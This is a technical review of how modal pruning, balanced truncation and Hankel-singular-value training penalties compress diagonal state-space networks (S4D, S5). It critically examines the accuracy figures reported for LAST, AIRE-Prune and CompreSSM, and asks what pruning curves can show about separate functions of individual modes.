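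Without the cross terms, the scores show only that the energy lost by deleting m modes lies between zero and (Σᵢ√Eᵢ)², which is at most m times the sum of the scores. Low scores can therefore guarantee that a group is unimportant to the layer's linear output under white noise. If 38 modes have scores totalling 0.001% of the layer's energy, deleting all of them loses at most 0.038% of that energy.

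The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows, though. Suppose a layer consists of a hundred identical modes, each with energy E, whose outputs add in phase. The layer's energy is 10,000E, so each mode scores 0.01% and the hundred scores add up to 1%, but deleting all hundred modes removes their entire output.

High scores guarantee nothing about a group, because the lower end of the range is zero whatever the scores are. They are also weak evidence that a mode does something of its own. In the pair with equal signs, both modes score highly, since deleting either one alone loses about a quarter of the pair's energy. But either mode can almost fully replace the other if its output weight is doubled. Deleting the 0.89 mode and doubling the output weight of the 0.90 mode leaves an error of exactly 0.9ᵗ − 0.89ᵗ, with an energy of 0.023 out of 20.12. Deleting the 0.90 mode and doubling the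 weight of the 0.89 mode gives the same error with the sign reversed.

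## Does balanced truncation remove modes?

Norm scores rate each mode separately, so they miss the overlaps between modes. Balanced truncation, the other standard way to shrink a linear system, accounts for these overlaps. It rewrites the state in new coordinates, each usually a mix of many modes, and deletes the least important coordinates rather than deleting modes.

Moore introduced balanced truncation in *Principal Component Analysis in Linear Systems* (1981), and Glover developed much of its error theory in *All Optimal Hankel-Norm Approximations of Linear Multivariable Systems* (1984). Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to state-space networks, some of which kept most of their accuracy after losing 80% of their states.

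### The two Gramians

Two matrices, called Gramians, describe how the state connects to a layer's input and output. For a diagonal layer their entries are

Pᵢⱼ = bᵢbⱼ* / (1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ),  Qᵢⱼ = cᵢ*cⱼ / (1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ).

The controllability Gramian P measures how strongly inputs reach a state. Driving the state from zero to x takes an input energy of at least x*P⁻¹x (Ezoe and Sato, 2024, *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*). The observability Gramian Q measures how strongly a state reaches the output. With no further input, a state x produces output with energy x*Qx.

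Each diagonal entry of a Gramian describes one mode, and each off-diagonal entry describes a pair of modes, so the Gramians are usually full matrices even when the state matrix is diagonal.

The cancelling pair has poles 0.90 and 0.89, input weights of 1, and output weights of +1 and −1. Every input pushes both stored values the same way. Bringing both values to 1 takes an input energy of 0.36, but their outputs then nearly cancel, giving an output energy of 0.023. Setting one value to +1 and the other to −1 would give an output energy of 20.1, but it takes an input energy of 315. The states that are easy to reach have little effect on the output, and those with a large effect are hard to reach, so neither Gramian alone can show which part of the state matters.

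In both cases, about 6% of the input energy comes back out. The most efficient state, with the first value at 1 and the second at about 0.93, returns 32%.

### Balancing and the error bound

A change of coordinates z = Tx turns P into TPT* and Q into (T⁻¹)*QT⁻¹. If inputs can reach every part of the state and every part affects the output, some T makes both Gramians equal to the same diagonal matrix. In these balanced coordinates, each state is as easy to reach as it is to read. The diagonal entries, sorted from largest to smallest, are the Hankel singular values σ₁, σ₂, ….

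These values are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. A change of coordinates turns PQ into T(PQ)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so the Hankel singular values depend only on the layer's input-output map, not on the coordinates used to describe its state. The square of the largest value is the highest ratio of later output energy to past input energy, which is the 32% given above for the cancelling pair.

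Balanced truncation keeps the first r balanced states and deletes the others. If the original system is stable, so is the reduced one, and the H∞ norm of the error satisfies

σᵣ₊₁ ≤ ‖G − Gᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + σᵣ₊₂ + ... + σₙ),

where G is the original system and Gᵣ the reduced one. The lower limit applies to every system with r states, however one constructs it. The upper limit needs no separate correction for cross terms, because the Hankel singular values already include them. Like the bounds for modal truncation, though, it covers one linear layer and not the network around it.

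### Reducing the cancelling pair to one state

On its own, each mode of the pair would have a large Hankel singular value, 5.26 for the 0.90 mode and 4.81 for the 0.89 mode. Together they have the values 0.57 and 0.11. In balanced coordinates, the pair becomes

z₁(k+1) = 0.969·z₁(k) + 0.074·z₂(k) + 0.184·u(k),
z₂(k+1) = −0.074·z₁(k) + 0.821·z₂(k) + 0.184·u(k),
y(k) = 0.184·(z₁(k) − z₂(k)).

The system is the same as before, with poles at 0.90 and 0.89, but neither z₁ nor z₂ is one of the modes. The first coordinate, z₁, is proportional to x₁ − 0.93x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the modes' stored values, and the two coordinates feed into each other.

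Deleting z₂ also cuts this coupling, which leaves a single state with a pole of 0.969. That pole is slower than either original one. The bound limits the peak error to 2 × 0.11 ≈ 0.23, and the actual peak error is about 0.20. The alternatives are much worse:

| What remains | Pole | Peak gain of the error | Energy of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.90 mode | 0.90 | 9.09 | 4.81 |
| The 0.89 mode | 0.89 | 10 | 5.26 |
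| Nothing | none | 0.91 | 0.023 |
| The balanced state | 0.969 | 0.20 | 0.0044 |

Adjusting the output weight of a surviving mode reduces the error, but the best weight for the 0.90 mode still leaves an error energy of about 0.012, nearly three times the error energy of the balanced state.

The balanced state is still a rough approximation, because its peak error is about a fifth of the pair's peak gain of 0.91. The pair gives no weight to the newest input and the most weight to the input from nine steps earlier. The balanced state gives the most weight to the newest input, so it loses the delay in the pair's memory, although it keeps the approximate strength and duration.

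If both output weights are +1 instead, the Hankel singular values are 10.07 and 0.006. One state with a pole of 0.895 and a weight product of 2.0 reproduces the pair with a peak error of about 0.01, compared with a peak gain of 19. This state is not one of the original modes either, though it is close to both.

### The reduced layer has new modes

With more than one state left, balanced truncation produces a state matrix in which every state can influence every other. Ezoe and Sato then restore the diagonal form by computing the eigenvalues μ₁ to μᵣ of the reduced matrix Aᵣ, which gives Aᵣ = VMV⁻¹ with M diagonal. The new layer has poles μ₁ to μᵣ, input weights V⁻¹Bᵣ and output weights CᵣV, and computes exactly the same output as the reduced system. One reason Padhy and colleagues give for preferring modal truncation is that balanced truncation destroys the diagonal structure that makes these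 layers fast and stable, but this applies only to the matrix before it is diagonalized.

This step recovers the speed of a diagonal layer but not the original modes. The new poles are the eigenvalues of one block of the balanced matrix, and in general none of them equals an old pole. Each new mode's weights depend, through the Gramians, on the weights and poles of all the old modes. Shrinking a layer from 128 modes to 16 therefore does not keep 16 of the original modes and remove the other 112.

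Balanced truncation deletes modes only when the modes do not overlap. Both Gramians are then already diagonal, balancing only rescales each mode, and the smallest Hankel singular value corresponds to a particular mode. This never happens exactly within a single channel of S4D, because any two modes with nonzero weights overlap.

Other reduction methods also create new modes. H2-optimal reduction searches for the r-state system whose impulse response has the least error energy relative to the original's. For the cancelling pair, the best single state has a pole of about 0.965 and an error energy of 0.0043, almost the same as for balanced truncation. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Compression Method for Deep Diagonal State Space Model*, report that this approach outperformed balanced truncation on the Long Range Arena. However, they trained the reduced layers further, so the result reflects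 how well each method initializes training as much as how closely it approximates the original layers.

### Balanced and modal truncation on the same networks

Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024), in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, compared balanced and modal truncation on the same trained networks. Each network had six diagonal layers with 100 modes and learned to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft from the force that a shaker applied to its wing. The researchers trained one network normally, one with a penalty on the sizes of its poles, and one with a penalty on the sum of its Hankel singular values. The three networks were about equally accurate before any reduction. The table shows how many of the 100 states per layer each method could remove before the average test fit fell by 1%:

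| Training | Balanced | Balanced, corrected | Modal | Modal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28 | 43 | 3 | 35 |
| Penalty on pole sizes | 56 | 73 | 0 | 91 |
| Penalty on Hankel singular values | 89 | 91 | 18 | 76 |

The corrected versions, which control engineers call singular perturbation, assume that the removed states settle instantly, then add those states' steady output back to the layer. In modal form, this replaces each deleted mode with a fixed multiple of the current input.

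With the penalty on Hankel singular values, plain balanced truncation removed 89 states and plain modal truncation removed 18. The penalty did not push any pole towards zero, so the network became compressible without its modes becoming short-lived. But the gap is partly due to the crude version of modal truncation used, which deletes the modes with the smallest poles and ignores their weights. Scoring modes by a norm might have identified more than 18 removable modes. The correction also narrows the gap to 91 against 76, so much of what the fast modes contributed was close to a fixed multiple of the current input.

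The same effect is stronger in the network trained with a penalty on pole sizes. Plain modal truncation could not remove even one mode from each layer of that network, while the corrected version removed 91. In this type of layer, the state takes in the current input before the layer computes its output, so a mode with a pole of zero stores nothing but still passes its input straight on. Deleting such a mode without a correction can therefore damage the network. These figures come from one training run per penalty on one dataset, so a small difference between two counts means little.

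### Penalising Hankel singular values at larger scale

Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, applied the same idea to networks modelled on S5, with four or six layers of 128 to 384 states. After training, they used balanced truncation to shrink each layer until all layers kept the same share of their summed Hankel singular values. They did not retrain. As a control, they applied the same truncation to networks trained without the penalty, and they also compared their results with accuracies that Gwak and colleagues had published for LAST. At a pruning ratio of 80%, the test accuracies were:

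| Task | Balanced, with penalty | Balanced, no penalty | LAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9% | 11.1% | 62.4% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR | 81.4% | 21.1% | 17.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.0% | 51.3% | 80.3% |
| Path-X | 54.0% | 50.2% | 49.5% |

The control shows that most of the gain comes from the penalty, not from balanced truncation itself. Without the penalty, balanced truncation fell to about chance on three of the four tasks. It also did worse than LAST on digits and film reviews, even though LAST ignores overlaps. The comparison with LAST is loose, since Gwak and colleagues trained their own networks, and those for CIFAR and film reviews read each sequence in both directions. Still, a better error bound for each layer does not guarantee a more accurate network.

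On Path-X, the penalty helped at milder reduction ratios. The network kept 87.7% accuracy after losing 60% of its states, compared with 56.1% for the control. On the 1,024-step version of the task, the penalty barely changed the Hankel singular values and produced the smallest gain in accuracy.

Schwerdtner and colleagues claim in their abstract that their layers are "up to 10× more compressible" than standard ones. In their list of contributions, they instead claim that strongly compressed models are up to ten times more accurate. The largest accuracy ratio in their main comparison is about nine, from the digit results, where the control network was guessing among ten classes. Such a ratio depends more on the accuracy of guessing than on how many states a layer needs.

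The results at a 90% ratio are also unstable. For the same CIFAR setting, the main comparison gives 51.1% and an appendix gives 27.7%, both as medians over three runs. At an 80% ratio, the two figures are 81.4% and 80.3%, so the conclusion that networks can lose most of their states is better supported there.

Training with the penalty makes a network compressible, but it does not uncover unused capacity in a network trained without it. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that a linear change of coordinates cannot alter the Hankel singular values, which is why their method does not work on networks that others have already trained. In such networks, the values tend to decay slowly. Ezoe and Sato found few very small values among the 128 in each channel of a network trained on film reviews. By this measure, most of a channel's states contributed something to its output.

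### What retraining hides

Ezoe and Sato were among the first to apply balanced truncation to diagonal state-space networks. Their network had four layers with 16 channels each and 128 modes per channel, and it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 82.2% accuracy. They reduced every channel, diagonalised the results, and then trained the whole network again:

| Modes per channel | After truncation | After retraining | Trained only at this size |
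|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no truncation) | 82.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 50.1% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 50.4% | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 83.8% | 79.5% |

Truncation reduced accuracy to chance even when half the states remained, as the slow decay of the Hankel singular values had suggested. Retraining then raised every network above its original accuracy. Ezoe and Sato note that the theory of balanced truncation does not predict this recovery, and they do not determine its cause.

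Extra training explains part of the recovery, since the network that lost no states also gained 1.4 points. Retraining also started from the original network's other weights, including those that mix the channels, while the networks in the last column were trained from scratch. Ezoe and Sato did not test a network with the old mixing weights and new random modes, so the experiment does not show how much the balanced states contributed to the recovery. Their results on two other tasks were mixed. On arithmetic expressions, a network reduced from 64 to 16 modes per channel reached 53.9% after retraining, compared with 53.0% for the network that kept all 64. On matching pairs of papers, no reduced network beat the retrained full one.

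Neither accuracy column shows what the deleted states did. Accuracy is about 50% straight after truncation and about 84% after retraining, whether 64 or 124 modes are missing. Removing a component shows what it does only if the rest of the network stays fixed, so that any change in behaviour comes from the removal. Retraining can change the surviving modes' poles, the mixing weights and the other layers. The final accuracy therefore shows what a network of that size can learn from that starting point. If it matches the original, the deleted states may have done nothing, or they may have done something essential that the remaining states learned to do.

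The same problem affects CompreSSM, a method from *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* that truncates layers during training. In most experiments, it makes four cuts in the first tenth of training. At each cut, it computes the Gramians, keeps the fewest balanced states that hold a set share of the summed Hankel singular values, and diagonalises the result again. On CIFAR, this reduced the layers from 384 states to an average of 57 and reached 84.4% accuracy. Networks with about 57 states from the start reached 78.2%, and the full network 86.5%.

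The researchers conclude that the compressed networks preserve structure that small networks never acquire, but the benefit depends on the task. On film reviews, paper matching and Pathfinder, networks that started small did about as well or slightly better.

To test whether the choice of states matters, the researchers trained a one-layer network on digits and cut its state dimension from 256 to 32 in four steps. They removed either the balanced states with the smallest Hankel singular values, random ones, or those with the largest, and ran each version with ten random seeds. Removing the states with the smallest values barely affected accuracy. After random removal, accuracy dropped, then recovered to slightly above that of a network trained with 32 states throughout. Removing the states with the largest values caused damage that the remaining 90% of training did not repair.

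This is good evidence that Hankel singular values identify which states are safe to cut during training, but weaker evidence about what the states do. The directly trained network learned the task with 32 states, so the permanent damage came from the parameters the network was left with after the cuts, not from having too few states. Because the network partly recovered after random cuts, its final accuracy also understates how much the deleted states were contributing when they were cut.

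CompreSSM also assumes that unimportant states stay unimportant. To check this, the researchers tracked the Hankel singular values of a small layer from step to step and found that their order rarely changed. But the researchers matched the values by size, not by the part of the state each represented, so a value that stays third largest throughout training could belong to different mixtures of modes at different times.

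One variant keeps cutting 10% of the states until validation accuracy drops. On the digit task, the final size ranged from 15 to 230 states across random seeds, and the 15-state network still reached 96.8% accuracy. Some of this spread comes from noise in the stopping rule, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the task requires a particular set of memory units.

### Order is a property of the whole map

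Control engineers define the order of a system as the smallest number of states that can reproduce its input-output map exactly. This number equals the number of nonzero Hankel singular values. If a diagonal layer's modes all have distinct poles and nonzero weights, no system with fewer states can reproduce the layer exactly, so its order is its number of modes. Researchers call such a layer compressible when a system of much lower order approximates it closely.

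A layer's closeness to a low-order system does not determine how much each original mode contributes to the output. The pair with poles 0.90 and 0.89 and two output weights of +1 has Hankel singular values of 10.07 and 0.006. Suppose a second layer has one mode with a pole of 0.895 and a weight product of 2.0, and another with a weight product of zero. Its Hankel singular values are 10.05 and 0. The two layers compute nearly the same output for every input, and balanced truncation reduces both to essentially the same single state. But deleting either mode from the first layer roughly halves its output. In the second layer, deleting the zero-weight mode changes nothing, and deleting the other removes the entire output.

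## How much accuracy is lost when modes are pruned from S4D and S5?

Balanced truncation mostly needed a training penalty or retraining to keep a network accurate. LAST and AIRE-Prune use neither. They score the modes of an ordinary trained network, delete the lowest-scoring ones and leave the other weights unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from the deletion.

### Tasks and protocol

Gwak and colleagues tested LAST on ten classification tasks, six of them from the Long Range Arena. In ListOps, the network computes the result of nested operations on digits. In Text, it judges whether a film review is positive, and in Retrieval, whether citations link two papers. In Image, it classifies grey-scale CIFAR pictures, and in Pathfinder and its longer version, Path-X, it determines whether a path joins two points. In the seventh task, Speech Commands, it identifies which of 35 words is spoken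 in a recording of 16,000 audio samples. In the other three, it reads handwritten digits, digits with their pixels shuffled, or colour CIFAR images one pixel at a time. The researchers trained S5 on all ten tasks and S4D on all but the two handwritten-digit tasks, with three random seeds each.

The one-shot pruning method scores every mode once, masks the lowest-scoring modes together, and tests the network without further training. Masking gives the same output as deleting the modes but keeps the matrices at their original size. This suits S4D, which runs its channels in parallel and would lose its regular layout if some channels kept more modes than others.

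The researchers tried pruning ratios from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Even at 100%, one conjugate pair remains in each layer.

For each task, they reported the highest pruning ratio at which LAST lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and tested the competing methods at that same ratio. LAST's average loss was therefore bound to be below one point, so the ratio is the more informative result. This also favours LAST in the comparisons, because a competitor may lose little accuracy at a slightly lower ratio but much more at LAST's.

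### What LAST removed

S5 lost 33% of its modes on average at a cost of 0.52 points, and S4D lost 25% at a cost of 0.32 points. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | S5 states per layer | S5 unpruned | Removed | S5 pruned | S4D unpruned | Removed | S4D pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 16 | 61.48 | 0% | 61.48 | 56.42 | 10% | 56.27 |
| Text | 192 | 88.88 | 60% | 88.52 | 86.40 | 80% | 85.95 |
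| Retrieval | 256 | 91.20 | 50% | 90.42 | 90.46 | 60% | 89.46 |
| Image | 384 | 87.30 | 30% | 86.34 | 77.02 | 0% | 77.02 |
| Pathfinder | 256 | 95.15 | 30% | 94.45 | 87.94 | 10% | 87.83 |
| Path-X | 256 | 98.41 | 30% | 97.95 | 88.07 | 0% | 88.07 |
| Speech Commands | 128 | 96.43 | 20% | 96.31 | 94.69 | 10% | 94.61 |
| Digits | 128 | 99.55 | 50% | 99.01 | – | – | – |
| Shuffled digits | 128 | 98.39 | 30% | 98.09 | – | – | – |
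| Colour CIFAR | 384 | 88.52 | 30% | 87.53 | 83.97 | 30% | 83.21 |

Gwak and colleagues' introduction says that an average of 26.25% of S4D's states were pruned, but the correct average is 25%. The higher figure comes from counting Path-X as 10% pruned, as one of their appendix tables labels it. The same row of that table shows that all 64 states per channel remained and accuracy was unchanged.

The 0% for S4D on Image comes from a numerical failure and does not show that the network needs all its modes. The H∞ scores were so small that they fell below the precision of the number format, so the method couldn't rank them. Ranking the logarithms of the scores would probably have avoided this.

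The S4D networks were also weak before pruning. They averaged about 81% on the Long Range Arena, against 84.9% in Smith and colleagues' comparison, and scored 88.07% on Path-X, against the 97.5% reported by Orvieto and colleagues. A well-trained network may tolerate more or less pruning than these did.

After pruning, state-space layers can still handle audio at a different sampling rate if the step size Δ changes to match. With audio at half the training rate, S5 scored 94.26% before pruning and 94.11% after losing 20% of its modes. S4D went from 91.23% to 90.83% after losing 10%. Both drops are smaller than the spread between seeds.

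### Random removal and other controls

These small losses would mean little if any third of the modes could go. Gwak and colleagues therefore removed modes at random from S5, and also tried several other rankings, always at the ratios in the table:

| What the method removes from S5 | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Random single entries of the weight matrices | 59.92 |
| Random whole modes | 29.53 |
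| Modes with the smallest weights, same ratio in every layer | 22.03 |
| Modes with the smallest weights, one threshold for all layers | 17.49 |
| The same, with scores normalised within layers | 18.07 |
| Modes with the lowest H∞ scores, same ratio in every layer | 4.32 |
| Modes with the lowest H∞ scores, one threshold for all layers | 7.51 |
| The same, with scores normalised within layers (LAST) | 0.52 |

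Removing random entries left the networks at chance, since guessing on the nine tasks where any pruning took place would also lose about 60 points on the ten-task average. Each mode in these networks has one pole and between 192 and 1,024 input and output weights, so removing a third of all entries damages practically every mode. Depending on how the mask works, removing entries could also set a mode's continuous-time value to zero, which gives a pole of exactly 1 and a stored value that never fades. This control is a good argument for deleting whole modes instead of entries, but it doesn't test the ranking.

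Removing whole modes at random tests whether the H∞ ranking matters, and in S5 it lost about half as much accuracy as guessing would. The ranking therefore helps preserve accuracy in S5. The researchers give no average for random removal in S4D, where the three H∞ methods differ much less (losses of 0.32 points for LAST, 0.39 for uniform ratios and 1.16 for a single raw threshold). Most of the 1.16-point loss comes from ListOps. So it is unclear how much of S4D's tolerance to pruning is due to good selection and how much to having thousands of modes per layer.

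Normalising helped mainly on Path-X and Pathfinder. A single threshold on the raw scores reduced S5's accuracy from 98.41% to 69.21% on Path-X and from 95.15% to 57.20% on Pathfinder. These two tasks account for about 90% of that method's total loss. On the other eight tasks, the raw threshold lost 1.0 point on average and LAST lost 0.5, though the raw threshold did slightly better than LAST on Text, Retrieval and Image. Normalising did not help the magnitude scores, which lost 17.49 points without it and 18.07 with it.

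Without normalisation, accuracy on Path-X varied widely between seeds, and Gwak and colleagues report it as 69.21 ± 20.57. If the second number is a standard deviation over three networks, at least one network must have kept more than 80% accuracy while another fell below 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the average describes the individual networks poorly. With LAST, the spread was only 0.22 points.

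Their Long Range Arena table also misprints the average for S5 with uniform ratios as 75.50%. The six entries average 80.50%, so uniform ratios did almost five points better than the raw threshold. The misprint makes the two look about equally bad.

### Why the tasks differ

The meaning of a pruning ratio depends on the network's initial size. S5 has 16 states per layer on ListOps, or eight conjugate pairs, so removing 10% means losing about six of the network's 64 pairs. Gwak and colleagues report that even this caused a large drop in accuracy. On Text, S5 starts with 192 states per layer and still has 77 after losing 60% of them, almost five times as many as the unpruned ListOps network. The people who chose these sizes were aiming for accuracy, so they had little reason to look for the smallest state that was sufficient.

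Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. On Text, pruned S4D keeps more than 40 times as many states per layer as pruned S5, although it looks more compressible by percentage. Pruning removes 80% of S4D's states and 60% of S5's, but S4D starts with 16,384 per layer, so about 3,300 remain.

Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder may not need a large state, because networks that started small did well on them in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*. Text and Retrieval are also the tasks on which LAST removed the most modes from both architectures. Pathfinder fits less well, since LAST could remove only 30% from S5 and 10% from S4D. A network that could have learned the task with few modes may still spread what it learned over many, and pruning without retraining measures only that spread.

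Starting size doesn't fully explain ListOps either. S4D has 8,192 states per layer on that task and LAST could still remove only 10%.

### AIRE-Prune's higher ratios

Padhy and colleagues report much higher ratios for AIRE-Prune, which ranks modes by impulse-response energy. Their S5 results are:

| Task | Removed by LAST | Removed by AIRE-Prune | Unpruned | After AIRE-Prune | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
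| ListOps | 0% | 20% | 61.48 | 61.48 | 0.00 |
| Text | 60% | 80% | 88.88 | 88.24 | 0.64 |
| Retrieval | 50% | 50% | 91.20 | 90.11 | 1.09 |
| Image | 30% | 65% | 87.30 | 87.30 | 0.00 |
| Pathfinder | 30% | 80% | 95.15 | 95.15 | 0.00 |
| Path-X | 30% | 70% | 98.41 | 98.41 | 0.00 |
| Speech Commands | 20% | 45% | 96.43 | 96.40 | 0.03 |

Padhy and colleagues' main result, 60.8% of states removed with a loss of 0.29 points, is an average over the six Long Range Arena tasks. The abstract presents it as covering both multi-SISO and MIMO layers, but it covers only S5. They compare it with LAST's average of 33% over ten tasks. The different task sets don't affect the comparison, because LAST also removed 33% on the six tasks.

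On S4D, AIRE-Prune removed 35% of modes on ListOps with an accuracy loss of 0.35 points, 90% on Text with a loss of 0.57, and 40% on Image with a loss of 0.70. The paper leaves the S4D entry for Retrieval blank and does not list Pathfinder or Path-X.

With AIRE-Prune, accuracy stays close to the unpruned value up to a high pruning ratio and then drops sharply. With the H∞ methods, it declines more smoothly as the ratio rises.

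Padhy and colleagues also transferred the surviving modes to smaller S5 networks, which ran 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the originals and had 19% to 65% fewer parameters. Gwak and colleagues did the same at LAST's lower pruning ratios, and their smaller networks ran 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast as the originals.

### Problems with the AIRE-Prune figures

Four of the seven pruned accuracies equal the unpruned ones to two decimals. This is surprising even if pruning had little effect, because deleting modes normally makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

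The coincidence is tight on ListOps, where the reported accuracy is 61.48% both before and after pruning a fifth of the modes. The test set has 2,000 sequences, so a single network's accuracy is always a multiple of 0.05%, and 61.48% must be an average. The unpruned figure is the average of Gwak and colleagues' three networks, which must have given 3,689 correct answers out of 6,000, since no other total rounds to 61.48%. If Padhy and colleagues also averaged over three networks, their pruned networks gave exactly the same total. Under the same assumption, the totals before and after pruning differ by at most two images out of 30,000 on Image, and by at most six out of 60,000 on Pathfinder, where the networks lost 80% of their modes.

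Ties like these would follow if the deleted modes had no effect, but the LAST results make that harder to believe. On Pathfinder, LAST removed only 30% of modes and lost 0.70 points. If both groups pruned the same networks and 80% of the modes were inert, LAST must have removed some of the few that weren't, or only part of a set of modes that cancel each other. That could happen, since the two scores rank modes differently. Alternatively, the table may repeat the unpruned figure wherever the pruned one was close enough. Padhy and colleagues do not comment on the ties.

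AIRE-Prune takes its unpruned accuracies from Gwak and colleagues. The figures are identical on all seven S5 tasks and all four S4D tasks, as are the results for LAST and the other H∞ methods. However, Padhy and colleagues list training settings and say that they built on the public S5 code, which suggests that they trained their own networks. If so, each reported loss is the difference between one group's pruned networks and another group's unpruned ones. Gwak and colleagues' unpruned S5 networks varied by up to 0.41 points between seeds, more than the average loss of 0.29 that AIRE-Prune reports.

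Padhy and colleagues do not report the number of seeds or any spread. Their S4D accuracy on ListOps, 56.07%, is probably an average, because a single run would give a multiple of 0.05%. They describe a sweep in steps of 10%, but report ratios of 35%, 45% and 65%. They count Retrieval among the tasks that lose at most one point by comparing its 90.11% with a pruned competitor's 90.93%. The loss from the unpruned 91.20% is 1.09 points, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that Retrieval misses the one-point limit.

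This doesn't show that the high pruning ratios are wrong. Even if each of the four ties were really a loss of up to one point, the average loss would still be below one point. AIRE-Prune may well remove far more modes than LAST for a similar loss of accuracy, but the 0.29 figure is much less certain than its two decimals suggest.

### Which layers lose the most modes

The papers disagree about which layers have spare modes. On Path-X, LAST removed many modes from the first layer of S5, while Padhy and colleagues report that AIRE-Prune prunes the later layers on both Path-X and Pathfinder, and removes entire layers at high pruning ratios. AIRE-Prune also keeps more modes in the early layers on Text and Retrieval. On Image, it prunes all layers fairly evenly until accuracy starts to drop, and on ListOps every layer matters even at low pruning ratios.

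They may use "entire layers" to mean layers with almost nothing left, since they also say that a pruning ratio of 100% leaves one conjugate pair per layer.

### Evidence from another group

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of LAST or AIRE-Prune on S5. The nearest independent evidence is in *S4oP*, where Deano, Ziche and Bombieri (2026) pruned whole channels from S4 and S4D. Pruning a channel removes all its modes and passes its input straight through. They chose channels at random, taking more from deeper layers, and raised the pruning ratio in stages. At each stage they tried several random choices, fine-tuned each network for an eighth of the original training time, and kept the best one.

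Their S4D network scored 87.25% on Text unpruned and 87.90% with 70% of its channels removed. On Pathfinder, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 97.54% at the same ratio. On ListOps, it fell from 59.70% to 58.75% at a 30% ratio and to 49.35% at 70%. As with LAST, Text was easy to prune and ListOps was hard, although the two methods remove different parts of the network.

The comparison is limited because fine-tuning lets the remaining channels compensate for the pruned ones, and keeping the best of several random choices raises the scores a little. Some pruned networks score higher than the original, probably because of the extra training, but Deano and colleagues report no unpruned network with the same amount of training. Their unpruned S4D also scores almost 11 points higher on Pathfinder than Gwak and colleagues' S4D, so it is risky to compare one group's pruned network with another group's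 baseline.

They also cut one layer at a time down to a single channel. On Text, cutting the first layer of S4D reduced accuracy from 87.25% to 66.11%, while cutting any other layer changed it by less than a point. In S4, cutting the first layer reduced accuracy the most on all three tasks, and brought it close to chance on Text and Pathfinder. For S4D on Pathfinder and ListOps, cutting any single layer reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

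## What do the pruning curves show about separate functions?

When Padhy and colleagues pruned S5 on Path-X, accuracy stayed near its unpruned level until they had removed about 70% of the modes, then dropped sharply. This result doesn't establish that a few memory units each had a separate function while the rest were unused.

The conclusion that modes have separate functions takes three steps. First, accuracy barely changed while the weakest modes were being deleted, so those modes did nothing. Second, accuracy fell after that, so the modes deleted next were in use. Third, each mode in use does something the others don't.

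If accuracy holds steady as modes are deleted, that doesn't show the deleted modes did nothing. A classifier is right whenever the correct class scores highest, so a layer's output can change a lot before any answer does. A deleted mode may also have carried information that a surviving mode carries too. When accuracy later drops, that shows only that a mode matters once the weaker ones are gone, and deleting the same mode first might not have lowered accuracy. A single accuracy figure also can't show whether the remaining modes do different things.

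### Three layers with the same curve

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions of two kinds, A and B, in equal numbers, and "yes" is correct half the time for each kind. It has one layer of ten modes and answers "yes" if the layer's output exceeds a threshold. If the layer has no output, the network always answers "no", which gives 50% accuracy. Here are three ways to build the layer.

- **Separate jobs.** Mode 1 gives a positive output when the answer to an A question is yes, and mode 2 does the same for B questions. The other eight modes have output weights close to zero.
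- **Ten copies.** All ten modes have nearly the same pole and weights. On an A question each contributes about +1 for yes and −1 for no. B questions carry fainter evidence, so each mode contributes +0.6 or −0.6. The threshold is 0.8.
- **A joint job.** Two modes form the delay pair described earlier, with poles 0.9 and 0.8 and weight products +1 and −1. The other eight are idle. A "yes" question always contains a pulse six steps back. A "no" question contains no pulse if it is of kind A, and a pulse at the newest step if it is of kind B. The threshold is 0.1.

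In the joint layer, the two modes together output 0.27 for the old pulse and 0 for the new one, so the network answers every question correctly. The 0.9 mode alone outputs 0.53 and 1, so the network still gets the A questions right but answers "yes" to every B question. The 0.8 mode alone never gives a positive output, so the network always answers "no".

Ranked pruning gives the same curve for all three layers: 100% accuracy until eight modes are gone, 75% with one mode left and 50% with none. Splitting the curve by kind of question doesn't help, because in every layer the last mode gets A questions right and is at chance on B questions. Other deletions do tell the layers apart, provided nobody retrains the network afterwards:

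| Modes removed | Separate jobs | Ten copies | Joint job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight weakest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The nine weakest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Five at random, on average | 75% | 100% | 68% |
| Only the strongest | 75% (A 50%, B 100%) | 100% | 50% (A 50%, B 50%) |
| Only the second strongest | 75% (A 100%, B 50%) | 100% | 75% (A 100%, B 50%) |

Removing modes at random easily identifies the layer with ten copies, but the other two layers differ by only seven points, which could be hard to see if results vary between training runs. Removing one mode at a time and scoring A and B questions separately distinguishes them better. The layer with separate jobs is the only one where removing one mode causes failures on A questions and removing another causes failures on B questions.

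Testing whether two modes have separate functions requires deleting each one in turn. In the joint layer, deleting the 0.8 mode breaks B questions and leaves A questions intact, but deleting the 0.9 mode breaks both kinds. The 0.8 mode can't answer B questions by itself, although the first deletion alone would suggest that it handles them.

Retraining would invalidate these tests because it could shift a deleted mode's function to one of the idle modes. The layer with separate functions would then look as if it had contained copies from the start.

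### What random removal rules out

In S5, pruning modes by LAST's ranking lowered accuracy by about half a point, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 30 points. If the modes were interchangeable, the two losses would be about equal, so some modes matter much more than others. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* found similar inequality among balanced states, where deleting those with the largest Hankel singular values did lasting damage.

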